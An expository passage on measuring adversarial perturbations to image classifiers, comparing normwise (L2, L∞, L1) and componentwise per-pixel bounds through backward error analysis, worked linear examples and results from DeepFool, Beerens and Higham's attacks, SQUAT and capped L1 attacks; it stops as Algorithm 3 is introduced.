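# Componentwise and normwise measures of adversarial perturbation size

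## What counts as a small change to an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the digit handwritten on a form. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label, even though a person would still give the original one. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, list medical imaging, transport, defence and finance among the areas where this weakness is a concern.

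Attackers and defenders both need to measure the size of a change to an image, and there is more than one sensible way to do it. A normwise measure reduces the whole change to one number, such as its length as a vector. A componentwise measure sets a separate limit for every pixel, which may depend on the pixel's value, so that ink can vary a good deal and blank background not at all. Both measures come from numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies errors in computer calculations, where researchers used them decades before anyone attacked a neural network.

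### Pictures as lists of numbers

A greyscale picture with n pixels can be written as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each entry is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. (A colour picture has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue.) All such vectors form the set [0,1]ⁿ. A classifier with c classes is a function F from [0,1]ⁿ to ℝᶜ that gives each class a real number, and its answer is the class with the largest number. Many networks end with a softmax step, which converts the c numbers into probabilities. Beerens and Higham leave this step out because it never changes which number is largest.

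The test images come from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784, and there are ten classes. The digits are white on black, so background pixels are exactly 0 and ink pixels are positive. This is only a storage convention, but relative measures depend on it heavily.

A perturbation is a vector Δx with as many entries as x, and the classifier receives x + Δx instead of x. The sum must stay inside [0,1]ⁿ to be a valid image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. The smallest perturbation that achieves a targeted attack is therefore at least as large as the smallest untargeted one.

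### Norms and tolerances

The size of a change Δx to an n-pixel image can be measured by its L2 norm or its L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, ‖Δx‖₂ = √(Δx₁² + … + Δxₙ²), and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, ‖Δx‖∞ = max |Δxᵢ|. Two changes with the same L2 norm can have very different L∞ norms. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28 and an L∞ norm of 0.01. Brightening only one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 norm, but the L∞ norm is 28 times as large.

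A change of length 0.28 is larger relative to a faint image than to a bold one, so Beerens and Higham report the relative 2-norm, ‖Δx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. This is still a normwise measure, because dividing by ‖x‖₂ rescales the total change but doesn't restrict where in the image it occurs.

A componentwise bound has the form

|Δxᵢ| ≤ ε fᵢ for every pixel i.

The non-negative numbers fᵢ form the tolerance vector f, which has to be chosen beforehand. The size of the perturbation is the smallest ε for which all n inequalities hold. *Adversarial Ink* takes its name from the choice fᵢ = |xᵢ|. Under this relative per-pixel bound with ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.8 may move between 0.72 and 0.88, a pixel of 0.05 may move by up to 0.005, and a pixel of 0 cannot move. One can also use only a zero mask, which keeps zero pixels at zero and may leave the others without a proportional limit.

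Both the relative bound and the L∞ bound limit the change to each pixel. Setting every fᵢ to 1 in the componentwise bound gives the L∞ bound, ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ ε. Unlike the relative bound, the L∞ bound is absolute, so a background pixel can change by as much as one in the middle of a pen stroke.

The relative per-pixel bound is stricter than the relative 2-norm bound at the same ε. If every pixel moves by at most a fraction ε of its own value, then squaring the n inequalities, adding them and taking the square root gives ‖Δx‖₂ ≤ ε‖x‖₂. The converse fails because any change to a zero pixel violates the per-pixel bound, whatever ε is.

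### Backward error

Componentwise and normwise measures grew out of a question about computed answers. Suppose a computer solves a system of linear equations Mz = b and, because of rounding, returns ẑ instead of the true solution z. The forward error is the distance from ẑ to z. The backward error is the size of the smallest change to the data that makes ẑ exactly right. Backward error is useful because, as *What Is Backward Error?* (Higham, 2020) explains, a computed answer is as good as anyone can expect if its backward error is about as large as the uncertainty already in the data.

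Two separate springs make a small example. One has stiffness 2 and carries a load of 3.5; the other has stiffness 4 and carries a load of 4. Stiffness times extension equals load, so

2·z₁ + 0·z₂ = 3.5
0·z₁ + 4·z₂ = 4

and the true extensions are 1.75 and 1. Now let a very sloppy computer return ẑ = (2, 1). The equation for the stiffer spring holds. The other is off by 0.5, because 2 × 2 = 4. Keep the loads as they are, and look for the smallest change to the four coefficients that makes (2, 1) correct.

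If "smallest" refers to the L2 length of all four changes together, the best repair lowers the stiffness from 2 to 1.8 and changes the 0 beside it to −0.1, since 1.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. This change has length √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224. If each coefficient may change only in proportion to its own size, both zeros stay zero and the stiffness has to fall to 1.75, a change of 0.25, or 12.5 per cent. The L2 repair is shorter, but its −0.1 represents a connection between two springs that are not connected.

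The question has the same structure for classifiers. Let y = F(x) be the output for the original image and Δy the change in output that an attacker wants. The problem is to find the smallest Δx for which F(x + Δx) = y + Δy. Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues (2021) first posed it this way in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, measuring Δx in a norm. Beerens and Higham then added the componentwise version. Numerical analysts want an algorithm to have a small backward error, but for a classifier a small backward error means that a slight change to the image is enough to produce a wrong label.

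The condition number is the worst-case ratio of relative output change to relative input change, for small changes. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most the condition number times the backward error. For a classifier F, we compute the condition number from the Jacobian A, the c × n matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels, because F(x + Δx) is close to F(x) + AΔx when Δx is small.

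### Wilkinson and after

James Wilkinson, a British numerical analyst, developed and popularised backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. He applied it to the zeros of polynomials before linear algebra, where Higham thinks it had its biggest successes. According to Hammarling and Higham, Wilkinson attributed the first such analysis to a 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, and also gave great credit to an unpublished report by Wallace Givens.

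Wilkinson's results for linear equations bounded the changes in a norm. Explicit formulas for the backward error itself came from other people, and Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, set the two main ones side by side. Write r = b − Mẑ for the residual, the amount by which the computed answer misses. Let E hold the tolerances for the entries of M, and g those for the entries of b. Then

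normwise backward error = ‖r‖ / (‖E‖ ‖ẑ‖ + ‖g‖),

componentwise backward error = maxᵢ |rᵢ| / (E|ẑ| + g)ᵢ,

where 0/0 counts as 0 and any other number over 0 as infinity. J. L. Rigal and J. Gaches derived the normwise formula in 1967. The componentwise one is by Werner Oettli and William Prager and is three years older, but Higham and Higham date the trend towards componentwise analysis to a paper that Robert Skeel published in 1979.

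We can check the formulas on the springs. With ‖E‖ = 1 and g = 0, the normwise formula gives 0.5 / √5 ≈ 0.224. With E = |M| and g = 0, the componentwise formula gives 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125, which matches the earlier 12.5 per cent.

The 1992 paper is about matrices with a pattern that a perturbation should preserve, such as symmetry. It also uses the substitution Δxᵢ = fᵢvᵢ, which expresses each change as its tolerance fᵢ times a new variable vᵢ. The bound |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε fᵢ then becomes ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε, which turns a componentwise problem into an L∞ problem in the rescaled variables vᵢ. Where fᵢ = 0, the change is zero whatever vᵢ is. Desmond Higham, an author of both papers, reused the substitution on pixels three decades later.

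### Why zeros should stay zero

Numerical analysts cared about zeros mainly because of sparse matrices, in which nearly all entries are zero. A matrix that describes a large structure or network typically has a non-zero entry only where two parts touch. In *Solving Sparse Linear Systems with Sparse Backward Error*, Arioli, Demmel and Duff (1988) pointed out that Wilkinson's view lets every entry of the change be equally large, so the "nearby" problem may have a dense matrix even when the original is very sparse. They found this unsatisfactory because a zero may mean that two parts are not physically connected, as with the two springs, and the modeller then knows its value exactly.

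Very small entries raise a similar difficulty. The guide to LAPACK, a widely used library of linear-algebra routines, gives an example on Netlib of a diagonal system, in which each unknown is one number divided by another and comes out accurately. If one diagonal entry is tiny and another large, the usual normwise bound can still overstate the error without limit. In *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem for neural networks, which is that a norm leaves the errors of different components "smudged" together.

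The other reason is how computers round. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 812.4 becomes 812 and 0.0008124 becomes 0.000812. The absolute errors differ by a factor of a million, but the relative error is about 0.05 per cent both times. Zero needs no rounding. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard model of rounding error to networks. In this model, the computer's result for a single operation is the exact result times (1 + δ), where |δ| is at most a small constant u, the machine epsilon. A bound of the form |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ| fits errors of this kind. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units. Expressing one entry in millimetres instead of metres leaves its relative change the same but alters its share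 of an L2 norm.

Even so, Arioli and colleagues, who argued for preserving zeros, allowed some of them to change. They ran into systems whose true solution has zero components. The computed solution usually has rounding noise in those components, and then both |rᵢ| and the denominator in the Oettli–Prager formula can be tiny and of similar size, so their ratio stays large however often one refines the solution. For those equations, they replaced the tolerance |bᵢ| with a larger one, which meant zeros in b could change, but they kept the zeros of the matrix.

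Neither reason automatically applies to images. An attacker's changes, unlike rounding errors, need not be proportional to the pixel values. A black pixel in a scan records that there was no ink at that spot, but doesn't imply that there couldn't have been any. Whether a zero background should be treated like a missing spring depends on what the image shows and what the attacker can alter, physically or digitally.

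### The smallest change for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can work out each of these sizes by hand. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + d, with a weight wᵢ for each pixel and an offset d. The sign of the score determines the class. Suppose the image has score m > 0, called its margin. A perturbation Δx that brings the score to zero, the boundary between the classes, must satisfy w·Δx = −m.

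How small can it be? By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·Δx| is at most ‖w‖₂‖Δx‖₂, so ‖Δx‖₂ is at least m/‖w‖₂. For L∞, each term |wᵢΔxᵢ| is at most |wᵢ|‖Δx‖∞. Adding these up gives m ≤ ‖w‖₁‖Δx‖∞, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With a tolerance vector, each term is at most |wᵢ| ε fᵢ, hence m ≤ ε(|w|·f). One perturbation reaches each of these limits exactly:

- L2: size m/‖w‖₂, with Δx = −(m/‖w‖₂²) w
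- L∞: size m/‖w‖₁, with Δxᵢ = −(m/‖w‖₁) sign(wᵢ)
- componentwise: ε = m/(|w|·f), with Δxᵢ = −ε fᵢ sign(wᵢ)

All three are cases of Hölder's inequality. *Componentwise Perturbation Theory for Linear Systems With Multiple Right-Hand Sides* (Higham and Higham, 1992) uses this inequality to find the smallest solution of a single linear equation in any p-norm. Dividing the L2 size by ‖x‖₂ gives the relative 2-norm size, m/(‖w‖₂‖x‖₂), which is also Higham's formula for the backward error of an inner product.

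The L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. The L∞ solution changes every pixel that has a non-zero weight by the same amount. Under the relative per-pixel bound, the brightest pixels change most, and each pixel's change depends on the sign of its weight but not the weight's size.

Take a picture with four pixels, x = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.5), so two are blank and two have ink. Let the weights be w = (−3, −2, 1, −1) and the offset 0.3. The score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6. The ingredients are ‖w‖₂ = √15 ≈ 3.873, ‖w‖₁ = 7, |w|·|x| = 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and ‖x‖₂ ≈ 0.943. The smallest L2 change is therefore 0.6/3.873 ≈ 0.155, or 0.164 as a relative 2-norm. The smallest L∞ change is 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086, and the smallest relative per-pixel ε is 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.462. Here are the three perturbations, each with its size under every measure:

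| Smallest in | Δx | L2 | Relative 2-norm | L∞ | Relative per-pixel ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.12, 0.08, −0.04, 0.04) | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.120 | infinite |
| L∞ | (0.086, 0.086, −0.086, 0.086) | 0.171 | 0.182 | 0.086 | infinite |
| Relative per-pixel | (0, 0, −0.369, 0.231) | 0.435 | 0.462 | 0.369 | 0.462 |

The pixel values in all three perturbed pictures stay between 0 and 1, but the formulas do not guarantee this. For example, a blank pixel with a positive weight would need a value below 0, which would require solving the problem again with the limits as constraints.

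The per-pixel solution is 2.8 times as long as the L2 solution because the classifier is most sensitive to changes in the pixels that are blank in this image. In the L2 solution, changes to the two blank pixels account for 0.52 of the required 0.6 drop in the score. The relative bound does not allow blank pixels to change, so the two inked pixels must produce the whole drop, and each changes by 46 per cent of its value.

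A neural network is not linear, but it is nearly linear close to a given image. For two classes, the margin is the difference between their outputs, and the difference between the corresponding rows of the Jacobian replaces w. Attack algorithms start from this approximation. It gets worse as the perturbation grows, so it is more reliable for a change of 16 per cent in relative 2-norm than for one of 46 per cent.

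## The case for one norm over the whole image

For the linear classifier in the last example, the smallest L2 change was m/‖w‖₂, which is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two classes. An image with n pixels is a point in n-dimensional space, and any classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. The size of the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label is the straight-line distance from the image to the nearest region with a different label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an image as this distance. To score a whole classifier, it divides each distance by the image's norm, ‖x‖₂, and averages over the data, so the score is an average relative 2-norm.

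### What a single number makes possible

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to compare classifiers by the length of the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label. This distance suits the purpose because attacks and proofs bound it from opposite sides. The length of any successful attack is an upper bound. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some radius r changes the label, gives a lower bound of r. If the best attack on an image has length 0.9 and the best certificate has radius 0.3, the true distance lies between the two. If a retrained network then has a certificate of radius 1.0 for the same image, retraining has definitely increased the distance for that image, whatever attacks people invent later.

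A simple certificate needs only the margin m and an upper bound L on the length of the margin's gradient everywhere. A perturbation Δx lowers the margin by at most L‖Δx‖₂, so no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. For a linear classifier, L equals ‖w‖₂ and m/L is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For deep networks, m/L is usually smaller than the exact distance. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* that computing the distance exactly does not scale to large networks. The exact computation is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

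A normwise guarantee also covers componentwise attacks. An L2 certificate of radius r rules out every relative per-pixel attack with ε below r/‖x‖₂, because the relative per-pixel bound is stricter than the normwise bound at the same ε. A per-pixel guarantee does not rule out normwise attacks in this way. However, the normwise guarantee can be very pessimistic about per-pixel attacks. In the earlier four-pixel picture, it covers relative per-pixel changes up to ε = 0.164, but the smallest successful attack of that kind has ε = 0.462.

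A norm also doesn't require anyone to choose a tolerance vector. Under a componentwise measure, two laboratories with different tolerances would report different values of ε for the same perturbation, and would have to agree on which pixels matter before comparing results. The L2 length of Δx also doesn't depend on whether a file stores ink as light or dark.

We still have to choose which norm to use. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of classifiers that resist attack, has separate leaderboards for L∞ perturbations, L2 perturbations and common corruptions. Each entry lists the model's accuracy on clean images and its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. The benchmark's tests of whether attacks on one model also fool others used budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

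These two budgets allow quite different changes. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind the main leaderboard, consists of colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries each. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each entry by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels, but an attacker can also put all of it into one entry. The L∞ budget lets every entry change by 8 levels at once, which gives an L2 length of 1.74. Neither budget covers all the changes the other allows, so a model can rank high on one leaderboard and low on the other.

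In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) say that robustness is typically tested over a norm-bounded set of perturbations, and that this convention makes comparisons between attacks and models reproducible. They use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, with main budgets of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for the larger ImageNet photographs.

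### DeepFool and projected gradient descent

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the classifier as linear near the current image. For every other class, it calculates the distance to the linearised boundary with that class by dividing the gap between that class's output and the original class's output by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image to the nearest of these boundaries, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. The same method works for L∞ and other norms with a different formula for the step.

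The DeepFool paper compares its attack with the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, according to the sign of the gradient. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average relative 2-norm was 0.047 with the sign method and 0.0019 with DeepFool. For CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier, it was 0.035 with the sign method and 0.0027 with DeepFool. GoogLeNet therefore looks more robust than CaffeNet under the sign method but less robust under DeepFool, which found shorter perturbations for both networks.

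The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sign method, because changing all pixels by equal amounts is efficient in L∞ but not in L2. The comparison also used one step size for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 per cent of the images. The reversal is still a problem for anyone who treats the length of an attack's perturbation as the distance to the boundary.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a fixed budget ε. It repeatedly moves the image a short way along the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) to increase the loss. Whenever the total change becomes longer than ε, the L2 version shrinks it back to length ε. For each image, the attack either succeeds or fails at that budget. A minimum-norm attack such as DeepFool gives results for all budgets at once, because an image withstands the attack at ε if the perturbation found for it is longer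 than ε.

### An attack from backward error

Beerens and Higham present the method in *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* as two algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes an image x with output y = F(x) and a target class, and has four steps.

The argument starts from the linear approximation y + AΔx, where A is the Jacobian at x. Under this approximation, a perturbation Δx that reaches a chosen output ŷ must satisfy AΔx = ŷ − y. For MNIST this is a system of 10 equations in 784 unknowns, which normally has infinitely many solutions.

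The next step picks the shortest of them, the solution of

min ‖Δx‖₂ subject to AΔx = ŷ − y.

The perturbation is Δx = A†(ŷ − y), where A† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of A. When the rows of A are linearly independent, A† = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The attack succeeds with any output ŷ whose largest entry belongs to the target class, so Algorithm 1 minimises ‖A†(ŷ − y)‖₂ over all such ŷ. This is a least-squares problem with linear inequality constraints and only ten variables, one for each class.

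A two-pixel classifier shows how much this can reduce the perturbation. Let the outputs be F(p, q) = (p, 2q) and the image (0.8, 0.1), so y = (0.8, 0.2) and the classifier chooses class 1. An attacker who wants class 2 might try to swap the outputs. With ŷ = (0.2, 0.8), p must fall by 0.6 and q must rise by 0.3, a change of length 0.67. Leaving the first output alone and raising the second to 0.8 needs a change of length 0.3. The smallest change comes from choosing ŷ = (0.68, 0.68), which needs Δx = (−0.12, 0.24), of length 0.27. This brings the image to the boundary, where the outputs tie, and moving any further in that direction gives class 2.

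The last step accounts for the difference between the network and its linear approximation. Algorithm 1 keeps the direction of Δx but tries a finely spaced range of multiples aΔx. Before each test, it sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The smallest multiple that gives the target class becomes the attack. If the perturbation would need a larger norm than the image, Beerens and Higham count the attack as a failure.

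Algorithm 2 moves gradually and keeps the pixels in [0,1] throughout. At each iteration, it finds the addition δx to the current perturbation Δx that minimises ‖Δx + δx‖₂, while reaching the target class under the current linear approximation and keeping all pixels within their limits. It then adds only a fraction α of δx and recomputes the Jacobian. Beerens and Higham use α = 0.1 and 30 iterations. If the network were exactly linear, these steps would cover 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of the way to the boundary. The attack finishes with the same search over multiples as in Algorithm 1.

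The quantity ‖Δx + δx‖₂ is the length of the whole change from the original image. DeepFool minimises each step separately, starting from where the previous step ended, so the steps may not add up to the smallest total change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their method greedy and say that it may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

Beerens and Higham tested the algorithms on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an accuracy of 97 per cent. In 900 targeted attacks on 100 images, Algorithm 2 produced clearly smaller perturbations than Algorithm 1. They also made untargeted attacks by trying all nine wrong classes and keeping the smallest perturbation. Algorithm 2 then did slightly better than DeepFool and L2 PGD. Some of this advantage may come from the nine separate attempts per image, since the two rival methods were designed for untargeted attacks and ran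 as such. (Measured comparisons with componentwise attacks come later.)

### How far "optimal" goes

*Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* claims in its abstract that its attacks are optimal by construction, and therefore smaller in norm than those of existing gradient-based methods. The optimality claim is correct for the linearised problem. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest Δx for each ŷ, and the search over ŷ is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one.

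The argument fails in two places for the actual network. Algorithm 1 ignores the pixel limits until the end, then clips values to [0,1], which can spoil the solution even if the network is exactly linear. Algorithm 2 fixes this but still relies on a linear approximation at every step, which can be inaccurate when the boundary is curved.

Suppose a picture has two mid-grey pixels, and changing them by u and v gives a margin of 0.2 − 0.5u − 2v². At the original image the derivative with respect to v is zero, so the second pixel has no effect in the linear approximation. Algorithm 1 therefore changes only the first pixel and needs u = 0.4. Algorithm 2 recomputes the derivative at every step, but the derivative stays zero because v never changes, so it also ends at u = 0.4. Yet u = 0.125 and v = 0.262 also bring the margin to zero, with a length of only 0.29. In a real network a derivative is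 rarely exactly zero, so an attack would seldom miss a pixel's effect entirely, but it can still end at a perturbation longer than necessary.

A perturbation that is optimal for the linearised problem is not necessarily smaller than those found by other attacks on the real problem. That has to be tested empirically, and a slight advantage over DeepFool and PGD on one small network is only modest support for such a general claim. Beuzeville's publications list classes the 2021 paper and the 2022 paper that followed it as technical reports.

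### Adding second derivatives

In 2022, four of the six people behind the original method and a new co-author introduced SQUAT, an attack that uses second derivatives to account for curvature. It uses sequential quadratic programming, which replaces a hard constrained problem with a series of easier ones, each with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. SQUAT starts from a random image of the target class instead of the original image. Its first 2,000 or so iterations use only first derivatives. Each solves the same subproblem as Algorithm 2, apart from the pixel limits, and takes larger steps. The remaining iterations, around 20 per image in the paper's example, also use second derivatives.

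Beuzeville and colleagues attacked the first 500 MNIST test images on three versions of a small convolutional network. One had ordinary training. The other two had adversarial training, which uses attacked images to make a network more robust, one with L2 attacks and the other with L∞ attacks. The table gives the median L2 length of the perturbations from SQUAT and four competing attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | L2 adversarial training | L∞ adversarial training |
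|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 2.55 | 1.80 |

SQUAT has the smallest median on the ordinary network, by less than 2 per cent, and ALMA has the smallest on the other two. SQUAT also needed much more computation on the network with L∞ training, roughly 18,000 forward and 36,000 backward passes per image, against 4,000 of each for ALMA. The comparison omits the 2021 attacks, so the table doesn't show how much using second derivatives improved on them.

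The right-hand column also matters for the normwise case. With the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, L∞ training appears to give almost as much L2 robustness as L2 training, 2.41 against 2.59. With ALMA, the figures are 1.44 and 2.48. The distance to the boundary is well defined, but people can usually measure only an upper bound on it, and that bound depends on the attack.

### The same norm, but a different change

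Even an exact norm describes only the total size of a change. An L1 budget of 4 lets an attacker move four entries of an image all the way from 0 to 1, or 64 entries by about 16/255 each. To find out how much attacks depend on large changes to a few entries, Shirian and colleagues added an absolute cap c, so a perturbation has to satisfy both

‖Δx‖₁ ≤ B and ‖Δx‖∞ ≤ c,

as well as keeping the image within [0,1]. Like any L∞ bound, the cap lets black pixels change.

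They ran three existing L1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they lowered the cap from 1, where it has no effect, through 64/255 and down to 2/255, and looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95 per cent of its uncapped success rate.

All 18 combinations met this standard with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97 per cent of its success, and the median reduction in the largest single change was 80 per cent. The effective number of changed entries, defined as ‖Δx‖₁²/‖Δx‖₂², nearly tripled. (If k entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, this ratio is k.) For one attack on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.0 to 85.0 per cent.

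One possible explanation for the difference is that the capped attacks used less of their L1 budget. A follow-up test ran the uncapped attack on the images where the capped attack had succeeded, with the budget for each image set to the L1 norm of its capped perturbation. The difference remained. On ResNet-50, the median largest change to a single entry was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it, and the effective number of entries was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. Two successful perturbations can therefore have practically the same L1 norm even when the largest change in one is nearly thirty times the largest change in the other.

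The cap only works this well if the attack takes it into account from the start. When Shirian and colleagues ran an attack without a cap and then cut off the large changes, its success rate in one case fell to 3.8 per cent, 88 percentage points below that of the attack that respected the cap throughout. Results were also more mixed for adversarially trained models. For two models with L∞ training, one of the attacks kept less than 95 per cent of its success under all of the caps below 1.

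A few of the numbers cannot be accurate measures of a model's vulnerability. On one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without a cap and on 78.8 per cent with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search evidently missed some that would have succeeded. Shirian and colleagues attribute such cases to limited computing effort. In a separate test on ResNet-50, repeated runs narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

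A supporter of norms can accept all this without giving up much. The cap is an L∞ bound, and the effective number of entries comes from the L1 and L2 norms. Reporting two norms instead of one is enough to detect concentration, and it doesn't require judging which pixels are ink. However, these norms don't show where in the image the changes are, because moving the same changes from the ink to the background leaves all the norms unchanged.

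### The objection about visibility

Critics of norms often object that a small norm doesn't reliably predict whether people notice a change. Shirian and colleagues agree that closeness in a norm is not the same as perceptual similarity. They found that their capped perturbations also scored lower on two learned measures of image distance, but they don't claim that people wouldn't see them.

The normwise reply is that the main purpose of measuring a perturbation is to assess the classifier, not to predict whether people will notice the change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present DeepFool as a way to compare the robustness of classifiers, and a distance is useful for that even if nobody looks at the pictures. Beuzeville and colleagues give similar reasons for wanting small norms in their 2022 paper: to assess a network's vulnerability, to understand its robustness and to produce examples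 for adversarial training. Their definition of an adversarial example requires that a person would still give the image its correct label, but not that the person sees no difference. If a classifier misreads a visibly dirty 7 that everyone still reads as a 7, it has made an error that is a good reason to retrain it.

This reply is stronger for someone testing a model than for someone worried about a forged document, because a clerk may notice the marks. It is also stronger when the perturbations are tiny. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19 per cent of the image's norm, and at that size the choice of measure hardly affects what a person sees. For its two MNIST networks the averages were 11 and 20 per cent. In an example from Beerens and Higham, DeepFool makes the classifier read a handwritten 7 as an 8. A person still sees a 7, but with grey smears across the previously blank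 background.

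## The case for bounding each pixel relative to its own value

Beerens and Higham show the smeared 7 next to a second version, made with their Algorithm 4, that the classifier also reads as an 8. All the changes in this version are in the ink, so the background stays clean. They argue that it looks more natural. Uneven ink can come from a blotchy pen, poor paper or uneven pressure from the writer's hand, and in printed text the printer or photocopier may be at fault. Grey smears on blank paper have no such obvious cause.

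On this view, a perturbation can be visible, since someone may notice a patchy stroke and think nothing of it. A single norm can't separate changes to the strokes from changes to the background. Suppose a pen is running out and every stroke is 10 per cent fainter, so that a pixel of brightness 1 drops to 0.9. An L∞ budget that allows this fading also allows a haze of 0.1 over the whole background. The relative per-pixel bound with ε = 0.1 allows the fading but rules out the haze.

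### The appeal to handwriting examination

Beerens and Higham cite work on forensic handwriting examination, in which specialists compare documents to find out who wrote them, to support the claim that ink varies naturally. Line continuity, line quality and pen control vary widely, and all three are on a list of 21 elements that distinguish one person's writing from another's. Their sources are a 1999 textbook by Huber and Headrick and a 2009 article by Harrison, Burkes and Seiger.

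Forensic practice does support the basic observation. A US Department of Justice background paper on handwriting analysis, which cites the same two works, lists among the discipline's premises that no writer can exactly duplicate their own writing. The movements are too complex to repeat perfectly, so the form and quality of the letters differ from one copy to the next. According to the paper, photocopies also show too little detail for examiners to judge line quality properly. A 28 × 28 pixel image of a digit presumably loses at least as much detail.

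However, examiners study these features to notice differences. The Department of Justice lists pen pressure among the characteristics to compare. *Another Look at Handwriting Movement*, a pilot study that recorded the pen movements of 15 people on a digitising tablet, says that examiners routinely assess features such as pressure variation. An examiner with the original document and a magnifier would therefore look hardest at the ink, where the relative bound allows changes. The argument works better for a clerk who glances at a form.

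The forensic criteria also don't determine how large ε may be. The Department of Justice says that natural variation stays within limits, but those limits concern a particular person's writing, and Beerens and Higham don't convert them into a percentage of pixel brightness.

In handwriting, pen pressure usually changes over a length of stroke, so neighbouring pixels tend to become fainter or darker together. The relative bound limits each pixel separately. With ε = 0.3, one pixel may lose 30 per cent of its value while the pixel beside it gains 30 per cent, which doesn't happen with a pen. The bound excludes marks on blank paper, but it doesn't guarantee that the changes it allows look like handwriting.

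### From the bound to an optimisation problem

The attacker wants the smallest ε for which some perturbation obeys the bound and gives the output ŷ. After the same linear approximation as in the normwise attacks, the problem is

min ε subject to AΔx = ŷ − y and |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε fᵢ for every pixel i.

Beerens and Higham simplify this with the substitution Δx = Dv from the 1992 paper on structured linear systems, where D is the diagonal matrix of the tolerances f₁, …, fₙ. With their default choice f = |x|, vᵢ is the fractional change in pixel i, so vᵢ = −0.2 means that the pixel loses 20 per cent of its brightness.

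The equation AΔx = ŷ − y becomes ADv = ŷ − y, and the bound becomes ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε, with vᵢ set to zero for blank pixels, where it has no effect. The problem therefore reduces to

min ‖v‖∞ subject to ADv = ŷ − y.

Column i of the matrix AD contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to pixel i, multiplied by that pixel's tolerance. It measures how much the outputs respond to a relative change in the pixel. A blank pixel has a column of zeros, however sensitive the classifier is to ink there. In the earlier four-pixel picture, x = (0, 0, 0.8, 0.5), the weights (−3, −2, 1, −1) become (0, 0, 0.8, −0.5), so the two pixels whose weights were largest in magnitude no longer contribute.

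The same derivation gives a condition number for relative changes. If |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε fᵢ for every pixel, then to first order no output changes by more than ε times the corresponding entry of |A|f, where |A| is the Jacobian with all its entries made non-negative. Beerens and Higham therefore define

μ∞ = ‖ |A|f ‖∞ / ‖F(x)‖∞.

If we treat the score of the two-class linear classifier as its only output, μ∞ is (|w|·f)/m, the reciprocal of the smallest successful ε. For the four-pixel picture, μ∞ is 1.3/0.6 ≈ 2.17, so the smallest successful ε is about 0.46. A neural network has several outputs and isn't linear, so for real images a large μ∞ is only a warning that a small ε may be enough.

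### Algorithm 3

Minimising ‖v‖∞ has no convenient formula like the pseudoinverse solution for the L2 norm, so Beerens and Higham use an iterative method modelled on Algorithm 2.

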